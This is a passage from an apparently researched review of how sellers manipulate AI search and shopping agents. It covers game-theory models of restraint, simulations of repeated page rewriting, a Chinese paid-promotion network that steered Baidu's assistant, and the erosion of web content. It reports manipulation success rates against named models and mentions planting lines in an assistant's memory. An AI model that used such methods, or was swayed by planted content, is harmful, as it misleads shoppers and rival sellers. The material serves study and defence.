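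At 80% adoption, all four of the target's rivals had rewritten their pages. A target that used a single method, such as adding quotations, then ended up with less than the 20.03% share it would have had if nobody had rewritten anything. The five pages' shares add up to 100%, so the rivals together must have gained what the target lost, and many of them had stronger methods. This outcome therefore differs from the second condition, in which everyone joins and everyone loses.

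The researchers' own method did best because it read the competing pages before choosing how to rewrite. Its share fell by only 11.4%, to almost 29% of the answer, as adoption rose from zero to 80%. No rival in the test used it, though. If all five pages did, their average share would return to 20%, and a seller who had paid for the method would have to look for a better one.

More of these were general questions than shopping requests, and the rivals were simulated. The model also received all five pages directly, so a rewrite that made a page harder to find would not have put that page at a disadvantage.

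### Redistribution, waste and worse answers

When all the sellers manipulate the agent, there are three possible outcomes, and only two of them harm the sellers as a group. Suppose four honest sellers split $100,000 of profit equally, and the split stays equal when they all manipulate. The table gives each seller's profit in thousands of dollars.

| | Nobody manipulates | Everybody manipulates |
|---|---|---|
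| Manipulation only moves sales between sellers | 25 | 25 |
| It also costs each seller 5 | 25 | 20 |
| It costs 5 and worse answers reduce total profit by 20% | 25 | 15 |

The first row describes pure redistribution. It can ruin a seller who falls behind, but it isn't a prisoner's dilemma, because a group that divides a fixed sum can't lose as a whole. C-SEO Bench and the share measurements of Sourirajan and colleagues belong in this row. Puerto and colleagues suggest that honest methods lead to a zero-sum game and manipulation to a dilemma. That may be true, but the two experiments also used different measures. Recommendation rates can fall for every seller at once, while rankings can't, so the choice of measure could explain part of the contrast. Testing both honest and manipulative text with both measures would settle the question.

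When manipulation only shifts sales between sellers, its cost creates a dilemma if each seller still profits by joining in, because the sellers lose money as a group. None of the three experiments recorded what sellers spend, but prices outside the laboratory are known. If ten wristband sellers each bought the cheapest three-month package on Chinese shopping platforms, for 3,600 yuan, and their ranking stayed the same, they would together have spent 36,000 yuan for nothing. A single automatic rewrite costs far less, but the larger expense may come from having to replace each method as it spreads and loses its advantage.

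Worse answers are the most serious possibility and the hardest to establish. The four-listing test gives some direct evidence, since an assistant that refuses to recommend anything has become less useful to the shopper. The faithfulness scores in the table above also suggest worse answers, because the most successful method scored lowest. But these scores count any departure from the original page as a fault, even a true and useful addition. The most successful method also produced the best coverage of a question's key points (7.48, compared with 6.60 for untouched pages). Concise rewriting raised a page's share by 3.4 points with almost no loss of faithfulness, so success doesn't always require unfaithful text. The researchers took the scores when only one page had been rewritten, so the scores don't measure what happens to an answer built from five rewritten pages.

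*Mechanism Design for Generative Engine* (Xu, Guo and Xiong, 2026) comes closer to that situation. In its repeated simulations, optimisers adapted to ordinary defences by writing text that won citations but made the documents worse and added unsupported claims. Most of the *Toolflation* markets showed that such damage isn't inevitable.

Worse answers don't necessarily hurt sellers, either. In the earlier example of two wristbands that suit different users, manipulation reduced shoppers' surplus but left each seller with half the sales. Sellers share the loss only if shoppers respond by returning products, buying less or abandoning the agent. If shoppers never notice, manipulation can be harmful overall without being a dilemma for sellers, who would then have no common interest in stopping.

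### What would show a dilemma in a real market

There is much less evidence from real markets. Martinez found that the multi-seller tests show how pages interfere with one another once the model has retrieved them, but not what stable state a market on the open web would reach. Sellers there must first get their pages into the search results, and they can choose methods, copy rivals or give up.

Even the effect of one site's optimisation on its own visits is uncertain. Martinez describes a study by Watanabe and Nakayashiki (2026) of a website that optimised some of its pages. Visits to those pages from ChatGPT rose to 5.7 times their earlier level, but visits to the untreated pages also rose, to 3.5 times their earlier level, because more people were using ChatGPT. After allowing for this, the researchers estimated that optimisation had multiplied visits by 1.82, with a plausible range of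 1.31 to 2.54. A stricter check gave a 16% probability of seeing such a result by chance, and more visits do not necessarily mean more profit.

To test for a dilemma, researchers would need sellers' profits, after the cost of optimisation, at several adoption rates. Martinez suggests 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100%, and recommends measuring the effect on both sellers who optimise and those who don't. A marketplace could assign adoption rates to whole product categories, with a quarter of the sellers optimising in one and all of them in another. Assigning individual wristband sellers at random wouldn't be enough, because each seller's rewrite changes the results of all the others. Researchers could then compare optimisers with holdouts in similar categories to see whether optimising raises a seller's profit, and compare the categories at 0% and 100% to see whether all sellers earn less when everyone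 optimises.

The experiment would have to run long enough for shoppers to notice bad purchases, since the sellers' shared loss may come mostly from customers who leave. By then, sellers could also start reacting to what their rivals did the month before. The two conditions describe a single round, so they leave out these reactions. *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines* (Hu, 2025) instead models the same choice as a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

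## When sellers could hold back, and when they could not

When the same two sellers compete repeatedly, each can retaliate if the other manipulates the agent, and the fear of losing future profit may keep both honest. In *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines*, a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Xiyang Hu of Arizona State University works out when this threat is strong enough. The same kind of threat can let sellers keep prices high without an agreement, but here shoppers benefit when the sellers cooperate by not manipulating the agent.

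### A game with four numbers

The model has two sellers whose products shoppers regard as interchangeable. In each round they compete for a market worth 1 in total. Four numbers describe their situation:

- *p* is the success rate, or the probability that a seller's manipulation works. A seller who succeeds alone takes the whole market.
- *c* is the cost of manipulating for one round, as a share of the market's value.
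- *β* is the degradation factor, the fraction of the market's value that remains when both sellers succeed and the agent's answers get worse. At β = 1, nothing is lost.
- *δ* is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 for how much a seller values next round's profit relative to this round's.

If neither seller manipulates, each gets half the market. A seller who manipulates alone gets the whole market with probability p and half otherwise, minus the cost of manipulating. The honest rival gets half the market if the manipulation fails and nothing if it works.

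When both sellers manipulate, with p = 0.6, β = 0.4 and c = 0.1, both succeed 36% of the time. They then split a market worth only 0.4, which adds 0.072 to each seller's average profit. A given seller succeeds alone 24% of the time and takes the full market, adding 0.24. Both fail 16% of the time and split the full market, adding 0.08. In the remaining 24% of cases, only the rival succeeds and the seller gets nothing. After subtracting the cost of 0.1, each seller earns 0.292 on average.

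| What happens | Profit per round | With p = 0.6, β = 0.4, c = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| The seller manipulates alone (T) | (1 + p)/2 − c | 0.70 |
| Both refrain (R) | 1/2 | 0.50 |
| Both manipulate (Q) | 1/2 − (1 − β)p²/2 − c | 0.292 |
| The seller refrains alone (S) | (1 − p)/2 | 0.20 |

The order of these profits makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. If the market is worth $100,000 a month, mutual manipulation costs each seller $20,800, of which $10,000 is spent on manipulation and $10,800 is lost because of worse answers. At β = 1 the loss from worse answers disappears, and each seller loses only c. The first table of wristband sellers, in which manipulation cost $15,000, shows the same game with p = 0.6, β = 1 and c = 0.15.

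### How patient the sellers must be

Hu first considers a harsh form of retaliation called a *grim trigger*. Each seller refrains from manipulation until the other manipulates, then manipulates in every round after that.

A seller who always refrains earns R in every round. Future profits count for less, so the total is R + δR + δ²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − δ). A seller who breaks the peace earns T once and Q in every later round, for a total of T + δQ/(1 − δ). Refraining is at least as good when

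R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δQ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and rearranging gives δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − Q). Putting in the four formulas gives the lowest discount factor at which restraint can last:

δ* = (p − 2c)/(p − βp² + p²).

In the example, δ* is 0.4/0.816, or about 0.49. A seller who stops holding back gains 0.20 once and then loses 0.208 in every later round, so holding back is more profitable if the seller values next round's profit at least about half as much as this round's.

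An established firm would easily meet that threshold. At an interest rate of 10% a year, its monthly discount factor would be about 0.99. But δ also has to reflect the chance that the seller will still be in the market. A seller with a 40% chance of trading next month has a discount factor of about 0.4, which is too low for it to hold back in the example.

Sellers patient enough to reach δ* can sustain restraint, but they may still manipulate. If each expects the other to manipulate in every round, manipulating is each seller's best response, so permanent manipulation remains an equilibrium at any discount factor.

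Sellers need more patience to hold back when retaliation is milder. Under *tit-for-tat*, a seller answers one round of manipulation with one round of its own. The threshold becomes 1 − 2c/p, or 0.67 in the example. It doesn't depend on β, because the sellers take turns manipulating and never damage the market together.

The threshold also rises if sellers pay the cost only once, for instance to buy a reusable program. In the example, it rises from 0.49 to 0.65 under a grim trigger because the cost no longer reduces profits in later rounds. If manipulation also does no damage to the market (β = 1), the threshold reaches 1. Retaliation then doesn't reduce sellers' profits after the first round, so they gain nothing by holding back, however patient they are.

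### Why weaker manipulation can make restraint harder

Hu finds that a platform can make restraint harder by making manipulation less effective. Suppose the cost rises with the success rate, so that c = 0.1p, and β is still 0.4.

| Success rate p | Gain in the first round | Loss in each later round | δ* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.333 | 0.52 |
| 0.3 | 0.12 | 0.057 | 0.68 |

Cutting p from 0.9 to 0.3 divides the first-round gain by three. But the market is harmed only when both sellers succeed, which happens with probability p², so the harm falls to a ninth of what it was. Retaliation therefore weakens faster than the temptation, and sellers need to be more patient to hold back.

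The result depends on whether the cost is flat. With a flat cost of 0.1 per round, the same cut in p lowers δ* from 0.51 to 0.28, because the seller pays as much as before for a much smaller gain. The Chinese subscription packages described earlier charge a flat fee, so they fit this second version better, though sellers who can choose how much effort to spend are closer to the first.

Hu also describes *futile defence regions*, where limiting the success rate doesn't reduce what a seller can gain at all. Suppose that c = 0.1p, β = 0.4 and δ = 0.5. Refraining forever is then worth 1 in total, and breaking the peace is worth most at p = 0.5, where the total is 1.075. If a defence lowers the highest possible success rate from 0.9 to 0.6, the seller can still choose p = 0.5. Lowering it to 0.3 reduces the total only to 1.063, and in this example breaking the peace is worth more than refraining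 under any limit above zero. With a flat cost of 0.1, a limit below two-thirds would make refraining worth more.

A weakness in this argument is that the formula gives both sellers the same success rate in every round, so sellers at war would still keep their manipulation at a moderate 0.5. If they could choose separately, each would want to go higher, because a seller who went from 0.5 to 0.6 while the rival stayed at 0.5 would gain another 0.025 per round. Both would then push up to whatever limit the platform had set. A lower limit would reduce the damage they did, but it would also make the war less costly and so a weaker deterrent.

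Hu suggests penalising attempts whether or not they succeed, which raises the cost of manipulation without weakening retaliation. In the original example, a seller with a discount factor of 0.4 would refrain if the cost rose from 0.10 to about 0.14. At a cost of 0.30, manipulation would be unprofitable even for one round. But a platform has to detect an attempt before it can penalise it.

### Unequal sellers and crowded markets

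Real sellers differ in how well they manipulate, so restraint depends on the seller with the most to gain from breaking it. The table keeps β at 0.4 and c at 0.1 and uses Hu's thresholds for two sellers with different success rates.

| Success rates | δ* for the weaker seller | δ* for the stronger seller |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 0.5 and 0.7 | 0.33 | 0.70 |
| 0.4 and 0.8 | 0.20 | above 1 |

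In the last row, no discount factor is high enough to keep the stronger seller from manipulating. It earns 0.504 when both sellers manipulate and 0.50 when both refrain, so retaliation does not deter it, and the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma. Differences in cost and patience have a similar effect. Whether both sellers can keep refraining depends on the one with the lower cost or the lower discount factor.

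The paper's analysis of larger markets is less reliable. The paper concludes that restraint is easier when there are more manipulators, because manipulators share the gains. But the analysis varies how many sellers manipulate while keeping the total number of sellers fixed, so it doesn't show what happens when a market has more sellers. The formula for mutual manipulation also leaves out the probability that a given seller is among the winners. With the numbers used above, it gives each of two sellers a profit of 0.532 instead of 0.292, which would make mutual manipulation more profitable than restraint.

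The corrected formula gives a more pessimistic answer. With N sellers, a seller who manipulates alone gains p(1 − 1/N) − c in the first round. If everyone then retaliates, each loses (1 − β)pᴺ/N + c in every later round. If p and β are still 0.6 and 0.4, and manipulation costs a fifth of a seller's honest share of the market, δ* is 0.49 with two sellers, 0.75 with three, 0.90 with five and 0.96 with ten.

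A seller in a crowded market risks only a small share for a chance at nearly the whole market. The damage also almost vanishes in this version, because it occurs only when every seller succeeds. If answers got equally bad whenever two or more sellers succeeded, δ* with ten sellers would still be about 0.87.

### What real markets would change

Hu assumes that each seller can see, at the end of every round, whether the other manipulated, and calls this a best case for restraint. Real sellers see only rankings, citations and visits to their sites. If a manipulator earns T for L rounds before its rival notices, the condition for restraint becomes δᴸ ≥ δ*. In the original example, a seller with a monthly discount factor of 0.9 would refrain if it expected its rival to notice within six months, but not if it expected that to take seven. A line planted in an assistant's memory could easily go unnoticed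 for that long.

Sellers can also retaliate by mistake. A wristband seller's recommendations may drop just because a developer has updated the model, as the ACES tests showed with Gemini. If the seller blames a rival and retaliates, under a grim trigger both will then manipulate forever. Waiting for clearer evidence avoids some mistakes but gives real manipulators more time before anyone retaliates.

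The model also leaves out new sellers. A new seller that the agent never recommends earns nothing by staying honest, so the threat of being left with 0.292 can't deter it. A seller facing retaliation may be able to close its shop and return under another name. Both cases make restraint less likely, and established sellers who hold back may lose their customers to newcomers who don't.

β could make it easier or harder for sellers to hold back. Nestaas and colleagues found that AI systems recommended products less often when all the sellers manipulated, and Hu relies on this to set β below 1. But their experiment didn't measure how much the market shrinks, and Hu's charts simply try values from 0.2 to 0.8. When manipulation is cheap, the result depends on this unmeasured number. Hu cites computing costs of about $15 to $450 for one set of manipulation experiments. In a market worth $100,000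 a month, even $450 makes c only 0.0045. With a success rate of 0.9, δ* is then 0.64 if β is 0.4, but 0.99 if β is 1. If shoppers don't notice that the answers have got worse and keep buying as before, the true δ* is near the upper end.

Estimates of p vary widely. Hu cites search experiments in which direct attacks succeeded in roughly 95–100% of trials in some settings, while attacks from external pages reached at most about 25%. Hu also converts the rankings in another experiment into values of 0.80 to 0.95. That conversion probably overstates p, because success in the model means winning the entire market, which a product that rises to second place hasn't done. The more recent *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 308 cases each. Manipulated web content succeeded in 0% of cases with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 31.4% with Gemini 3 Flash.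 Sellers have no reason to manipulate when the success rate is 0%. At 31.4%, with the same low cost and β at 0.4, δ* is 0.82, higher than the 0.64 needed when manipulation works 90% of the time.

Finally, the model leaves out any response from the platform. Xu and colleagues include one in a different repeated game, where a seller sees the platform's current defence and rewrites its pages accordingly. The platform compares the old and new pages, tries to infer the seller's method and adjusts its penalty. Penalising features that manipulated pages share with good ones also demotes useful pages, so the platform's best penalty gets weaker as the overlap grows and is zero past a certain point.

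Their simulation of shopping requests, in which the platform warned the answering model about manipulation, shows how sellers might adapt. In the first round, the platform found that the rewrites relied mostly on formatting, such as bullet points and bold text. By the third, they imitated authentic sources and avoided looking optimised. A platform that reliably caught manipulation could punish it, which sellers can't do themselves. But if it caught only the obvious cases, sellers might learn to hide their manipulation, making it harder for rivals to detect too.

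### Sellers who only react

Sellers in Hu's model hold back only if they think ahead. *Learning Dynamics of Strategic Publishers in Generative AI Ecosystems* (Dekel, Madmon and colleagues, 2026) studies publishers who do not think ahead. In its model, a publisher edits its page whenever an edit would immediately bring in more than it costs, without considering how other publishers will respond.

Each page is a point in a mathematical space where similar texts lie close together. The AI system's answer is also a point, often an average of the pages it used. Publishers get more credit as their pages move closer to the answer, but they also face a penalty that grows as they move those pages away from the original text. Dekel and colleagues compare three ways of dividing the credit. Under winner-takes-all, the closest page gets all the credit. The other two, called softmax and linear, give every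 page a share that shrinks with its distance from the answer.

The researchers simulated five publishers 500 times, for up to 1,000 rounds each. Under winner-takes-all, the publishers almost never reached a point where nobody wanted to make another edit. Under the other two rules, they always reached that point when the system used all five pages, and the researchers proved that this must happen under the linear rule. The publishers settled less often when the system used only some of the pages, as AI search usually does.

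A three-page version of their example shows why winner-takes-all competition can go on forever. The pages start at 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 on a line. The answer is their average, 0.6, so the second publisher, whose page matches it, gets all the credit. The first publisher then moves to 0.65, halfway between its rivals, which also moves the average to 0.65 and gives the first publisher all the credit. The second wins it back by moving to 0.675, halfway between the other two, and the third can then do the same. The edits get smaller, but each one still wins all the credit, so some publisher always has a reason to make another.

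Publishers can settle down without showing restraint. They stop editing when another change wouldn't benefit them, and by then all of them may have moved far from what they originally wrote. The total credit is always 1, so together they lose whatever they spend on edits, as in Hu's model with β = 1. Higher costs always make restraint easier in Hu's model, but under winner-takes-all in these simulations they left the publishers just as unsettled and worse off.

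Stability and users' interests can also conflict. Winner-takes-all was the worst rule for publishers, but in most settings it produced the most relevant answers and citations. When the answers came entirely from the publishers' pages, however, its answers were less relevant than those under the other rules. Relevance here means only closeness in the mathematical space, so a false page could still score well.

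For buying agents, the closest match to winner-takes-all is delegation, where the agent picks one wristband and the other sellers get nothing. A shortlist gives several sellers a chance of a sale. If the comparison holds, then as more shoppers let agents make the final choice, sellers would have less reason to stop rewriting their listings.

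## What repeated optimisation does to shared information

When a seller rewrites a page, every agent that later retrieves it reads the new version, whichever shopper the agent is working for. The pages are therefore a shared resource that anyone can use and nobody has to maintain. This resource can decline through *pollution*, when sellers fill it with text written to win rankings, or through *under-supply*, when independent reviewers who test products publish less because fewer readers visit their sites.

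### Twenty rounds of chasing the same ranking

The adoption-rate experiments described earlier rewrote pages only once. *CHASE* (Gao, Su and colleagues, 2026) simulated 20 rounds of rewriting, using documents from C-SEO Bench. It covered six domains with 20 requests each, and five to ten documents competed for each request. Every round repeated the first three steps below, and the fourth took place at the start and then every five rounds.

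1. *Rank.* Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite ranked the documents for each request five times, in a different shuffled order each time, and the researchers averaged the ranks.
2. *Find the winning features.* A program measured 25 features of each document, such as its length, headings and statistics. A statistical model then picked the five that best separated the top 10% of documents from the rest.
3. *Rewrite.* GPT-5.4-mini rewrote about 29% of the losing documents, chosen at random, to bring them closer to the winners' average on those five features. Its instructions were to keep the facts and invent nothing.
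4. *Evaluate.* Claude Haiku 4.5 scored each document from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and usefulness.

The main result concerns *ranking–quality alignment*, the correlation between a document's closeness to the winners' features and its quality score. A value of 1 would mean that the documents closest to the winners are always the best, while 0 would mean that closeness doesn't help predict quality.

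| Domain | Alignment at start | Alignment after 20 rounds | Quality at start | Quality after 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 0.110 | 0.063 | 3.51 | 3.62 |
| Video games | 0.129 | 0.062 | 2.27 | 2.23 |
| Books | 0.022 | 0.004 | 3.02 | 2.84 |
| Web questions | 0.202 | 0.095 | 2.91 | 2.83 |
| News | 0.164 | 0.060 | 2.20 | 2.19 |
| Debate | 0.104 | 0.039 | 3.03 | 3.03 |

Alignment fell in all six domains, by 0.068 on average. Quality rose in retail, hardly changed in news and debate, and fell slightly in the other three. A separate model checked 3,472 of the rewrites and found fabrication in only 3.4%, so invented facts don't explain the pattern.

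Gao and colleagues tested whether any repeated rewriting would have the same effect by running a control in three domains, with randomly chosen features as the targets. Alignment changed by +0.001 in retail (compared with −0.047 in the main experiment), +0.014 in debate (−0.065) and −0.036 in news (−0.104). News is the most convincing comparison. In debate, the control started at only 0.009, so there was almost no alignment to lose.

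The effect is small, and alignment was weak from the start and varied considerably. In news, it was 0.191 after 15 rounds, above its starting level, before dropping to 0.060. Another version of the debate simulation, which differed only in how it selected documents for rewriting, started at 0.050 instead of 0.104. That gap, present before any rewriting, is nearly as large as the fall the researchers report for debate.

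In retail, video games and books, the share of recommended products that met the user's requirements changed by at most 1.3 percentage points, a difference shoppers would barely have noticed. The clearest harm was in web questions, where answers' coverage of a checklist of important aspects fell by about 15 points.

The simulated sellers copy whatever won the last round without considering what rivals will do next, and they see the winning features more clearly than real sellers would. The ranker also never changes, so sellers can exploit the same weaknesses for all 20 rounds. These design choices probably speed up the decline. However, the rewriting model's edits were meant to stay accurate, while many real manipulators don't try to be.

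### How a signal loses its meaning while the text stays good

Suppose an agent chooses among ten wristband listings, five for good wristbands and five for poor ones. Four of the good listings and one of the poor ones include a table of specifications. If the agent picks at random among the listings with a table, it gets a good wristband 80% of the time.

The other sellers notice that tables win and add truthful tables of their own. Every listing is now at least as clear as before, so a judge would give the texts a higher average score. But all ten now have a table, so the agent's rule finds a good wristband only 50% of the time. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop working once people aim for it.

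The loss occurs because the agent rewards the presence of a table rather than the figures in it. An agent that read the figures could choose better than before, since it could compare all ten wristbands. That may be why the shopping recommendations in CHASE held up while alignment fell.

The winning features became more superficial in some cases. In retail, the features that best separated winners from losers at the start included how much a listing differed from its rivals. By round 20, they included readability and bold text. In all six domains, the 25 measured features also became better at identifying the winners.

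A weaker signal could eventually affect what people write. *An attention economy model of co-evolution between content quality and audience selectivity* (2026) concludes that high-quality content lasts only if the audience can tell it from low-quality content and its producers are rewarded enough. CHASE leaves out this effect because its publishers never decide whether good work is worth the effort.

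### Many pages with one origin

Comparing pages protects an agent from a false page only if the pages have different origins. In *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, Yu, Kim and Kim (2026) simulated content farms, sites that publish cheap articles in bulk. They started with ten real web pages for each of 1,000 questions. In each of 20 rounds, they added one AI-written page per question, combining material from the real pages. By the end, AI-written pages made up 67% of the pool.

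By then, AI-written pages filled about 80% of the top ten search results and received 82–87% of the citations, depending on the ranker. The accuracy of the answers barely changed, with 68% correct at the start and 68–70% at the end. An AI judge rated 67% of the added pages correct, compared with 52% of the originals.

Someone who tracked only accuracy would therefore have seen no problem. But the new pages all drew on the same ten originals, so an error in one original could spread to many of the new pages. An agent that counted how many pages agreed would then treat the error as well supported.

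A Chinese advertising campaign is an example of this. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GEOHunter*, ordered two articles about an invented company from a GEO vendor, noted which accounts published them, and looked for other accounts promoting the same clients. They analysed 1,985 accounts on three platforms and classified 466,357 of their articles as paid promotion. On Bilibili, the median account had nine followers, so the articles were presumably meant for search engines and AI assistants.

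One client was a bicycle brand that 188 accounts named in 1,185 articles over about two years. Many of the articles described a hierarchy of "one king and four queens" with the brand as king. When the researchers asked Baidu's assistant Wenxin to rank road-bike brands, it repeated the hierarchy in two of three answers. Of the 98 references behind its answers, 51 had the brand or the hierarchy in their titles. A shopper who checked those references would have found dozens of seemingly separate pages in agreement.

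Accounts in the network had written 4.5% of the pages that nine assistants cited. The share rises to 20% if it includes every page that names the client, but some of those pages were probably independent. Both figures come from questions that the network's articles were written to answer, so they don't apply to shopping requests in general. Among 14 clients with long campaigns, those with more articles were no more likely to appear in the answers.

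### When nobody visits the sites that do the testing

The content farms in Yu and colleagues' simulation needed original pages to copy, and somebody has to pay to produce those pages. A site that tests wristbands may earn money from advertising or commissions when people visit. If an AI service reads the test and gives shoppers the result directly, the site loses that income.

Peyronnet (2026), in *When Search Eats the Web*, models the effect on all the content that AI services can collect. Four quantities describe it:

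- *e* is the extraction rate, the share of a page's value that AI services keep without sending a visitor back. A traditional search engine has an e of 0. At 1, publishers get nothing.
- *N* is the volume of useful content that AI services can reach.
- *Q* is the average quality of that content, from 0 to 1.
- *λ* is the depreciation rate, the share of the content's value that disappears in each period as it goes out of date.

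When e rises, some publishers block AI services and rely on subscriptions or licences. Those who stay open earn less and produce less. Some also switch to short-lived material, such as live data, which raises λ.

The best publishers are the first to block. In Peyronnet's worked example, an open publisher of quality θ earns (1 − e)θ and one that closes earns 0.6θ − 0.3, where 0.3 is the fixed cost of closing. No publisher closes until e passes 0.70. At e = 0.72, the best possible publisher (θ = 1) closes because it earns 0.30 that way, compared with 0.28 if it stays open. An average publisher (θ = 0.5) stays open, since it earns 0.14 and would earn nothing by closing.

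New content depends on the income of the publishers who remain. If that income can renew the pool at rate *n*, the volume settles at a share 1 − λ/*n* of the largest volume the web could sustain. The table applies the example's formulas at several extraction rates.

| Extraction rate e | Renewal rate n | Depreciation rate λ | Long-run volume | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
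| 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 0.72 | 0.148 | 0.122 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 0.738 | 0.124 | 0.124 | 0 | – |

The last row is the *erosion threshold*, where renewal only just matches depreciation. At or above it, the pool eventually shrinks to nothing. Below it, the pool recovers if the services extract less. The exact numbers don't apply to the real web, since Peyronnet chose them so that all three responses would appear before the pool disappeared.

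### Why more competing services extract more

A single AI service that maximises long-run profit stays well below the threshold, because it would otherwise destroy the pages it depends on. Competition weakens this incentive. In Peyronnet's example, two services split users equally and both extract at 0.54. If one raises its rate to 0.64, the average rises to 0.59 and the pool shrinks for both, but the service that extracts more still gains about 6% in profit, while its rival loses about 11%.

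Each service bears a smaller share of the damage as the number of services grows. The next table gives the rate at which no service would gain by changing its own, and the resulting volume and total profit from the formulas.

| Number of services | Extraction rate | Long-run volume | Combined profit (one service = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.537 | 0.63 | 100 |
| 2 | 0.615 | 0.52 | 95 |
| 5 | 0.690 | 0.36 | 74 |
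| 50 | 0.724 | 0.14 | 27 |

As the number of services grows, the extraction rate approaches the threshold of 0.738 without reaching it. Peyronnet proves this for any case where each further step in extraction does at least as much damage as the last. The proof assumes that the services plan for the long run. Services that considered only today's answers would extract more, and in this example seven of them would be enough to push extraction to 1 and drive the pool to extinction.

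Tracking user satisfaction would not provide early warning of this. For any given pool size, users in the model prefer a direct answer to a visit, so a service that followed their immediate reactions would keep raising its rate. Yet the rate that serves users best in the long run is no higher than the one a single service would choose for itself.

The model assumes that publishers earn their income from visits, but sellers fund their listings and planted articles from product sales. Under-supply would therefore mostly reduce the number of independent pages. If a pool has 60 independent pages and 40 from sellers, losing half of the independent pages raises the sellers' share from 40% to 57%, even if sellers write nothing new.

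### How much traffic publishers have lost

Peyronnet cites an estimate by Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan that Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written answers above its search results, cut traffic to affected Wikipedia articles by about 15%. They have since lowered the estimate to about 5% in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026). They compared visits from search engines to roughly 500,000 English articles with visits to the same articles in German, before and after AI Overviews became standard in the United States in May 2024. English traffic fell by 5.45% relative to German and, in a similar comparison, by 4.82% relative to French.

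That is about 100 million visits a month. The loss was probably larger on searches that displayed an AI answer, because only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States and Google showed the answers for only some searches.

A 5% loss is well below the dangerous level in Peyronnet's example, where an extraction rate of 0.05 shrinks the pool by just over 1%. But the data end in December 2024, and Wikipedia relies on volunteers and donations, so losing visitors may hurt it less than a site that pays people to test wristbands. Other sites may gain. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite Zhang and colleagues (2026), who found that Reddit communities received more comments after AI Overviews arrived, perhaps because the answers often link to Reddit.

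Some evidence also suggests that publishers are closing their sites to AI. Peyronnet cites a finding that about 25% of the thousand most popular websites restrict AI crawlers (programs that collect pages for AI companies), compared with about 10% of the top million. If popularity is a fair guide to quality, this fits the prediction that the best publishers leave first.

In *AI Information Synthesis and Content Polarization* (2026), another theoretical model, publishers behave as if AI didn't exist when it is too unreliable for any reader to choose. The loss of visits to Wikipedia suggests that AI search is already reliable enough for some readers to choose it, at least for simple factual questions.

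### Is it a race to the bottom?

Pollution and under-supply could reinforce each other. As sellers copy whatever wins, rankings become a poorer guide to quality, and careful publishers get less reward for their work. Some of them leave, so agents have fewer independent pages to check sellers' claims against.

Field measurements support parts of this account. In *GEO-Flag*, Chu, Leng and colleagues (2026) trained a detector to recognise optimised pages and applied it to 10,095 pages that Google Search and Gemini had returned for real users' queries. It flagged 8.9% of them, including 11 of the 54 from Amazon but none of the 613 from Wikipedia. It flagged 7.0% of the pages last modified in 2024 and 16.4% of those last modified in 2026.

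But only a fifth of the pages had a usable date, and Chu and colleagues caution that the rise doesn't prove that more sellers are optimising. In tests, the detector also wrongly flagged AI-written pages about 11 percentage points more often than human-written ones, so part of the increase may reflect the spread of AI writing.

AI writing has spread. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 24% of the pages open to crawlers in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited. Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026) gives a lower figure of about 10%, for English-language pages and without the same correction for detector errors.

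Visokay and colleagues also found that AI text was least common on the sites with the most important incoming links (11.6%) and most common on those with the fewest (27.5%). Search engines tend to favour well-linked sites, which may give agents some protection. This wouldn't have protected them from the bicycle campaign, whose authors were obscure but published on large platforms.

*The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) examined English-language websites newly published between August 2022 and May 2025. AI-written or AI-assisted pages were 33% more similar to one another in meaning than other pages were. Overall diversity fell in months with more AI text, but the study found no significant increase in factual errors. Its sample covered websites in general, so it can't show whether product claims have become less reliable.

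Competition may not always make the pool worse, because optimisation can add facts, as it did in most of the *Toolflation* markets. A seller who copies a winning listing by adding a wristband's depth rating improves the pool. Average quality also rose in the retail part of CHASE.

Agents can also reject bad sources. In a second simulation, Yu and colleagues filled 67% of the pool with pages that contained deliberate errors. These pages took about 19% of the top ten places under a traditional keyword ranker, but less than 0.1% when a language model did the ranking. Even with the keyword ranker, the answering model hardly ever cited them, and accuracy fell only from 68% to 66%. But these were general questions with known answers. A model may be able to spot a wrong date, but not a false battery life for an unfamiliar wristband.

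The strongest objection to CHASE is that developers can retrain their rankers. Once every listing has a table of specifications, a developer can train the agent to ignore the table's presence and compare the numbers in it. Sellers would then look for another feature that the agent favours, so the outcome depends on whether sellers or developers adapt faster.

The Chinese network changed its methods quickly. Tang and colleagues found that the share of its promotional articles on Bilibili with rankings in their titles fell from 50% in December 2025 to 18% in September 2026. The consumer rights broadcast that exposed such rankings aired between those dates, but the timing alone doesn't prove that it caused the change. The bicycle brand kept using rankings until early September, when 71 of 80 new articles took other forms. Many were "corrections" that called existing rankings or AI answers misleading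 and then gave the brand's supposedly real position.

Retraining also requires a measure of quality that sellers haven't influenced. For a wristband, that could be an independent battery test, but under-supply would make pages reporting such tests scarcer. A developer could instead use return rates or pay for the tests, but a web crawl wouldn't provide either.

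## Habits that buying agents share, and what they do to market shares

When shoppers use the same AI model, their purchases reflect both the pages it reads and its habits, such as a tendency to choose products in the top row or to accept the first offer that arrives. These habits can move sales from one seller to another even without manipulation.

### Why shared errors add up

Markets can work well even if individual traders choose badly. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) describes a 1993 experiment by Gode and Sunder in which simulated traders bid at random, except that they could not trade at a loss. They allocated goods almost as efficiently as human traders. But Aldridge points out that this result depends on the traders' errors being independent, and agents that run on the same model may all make the same errors.

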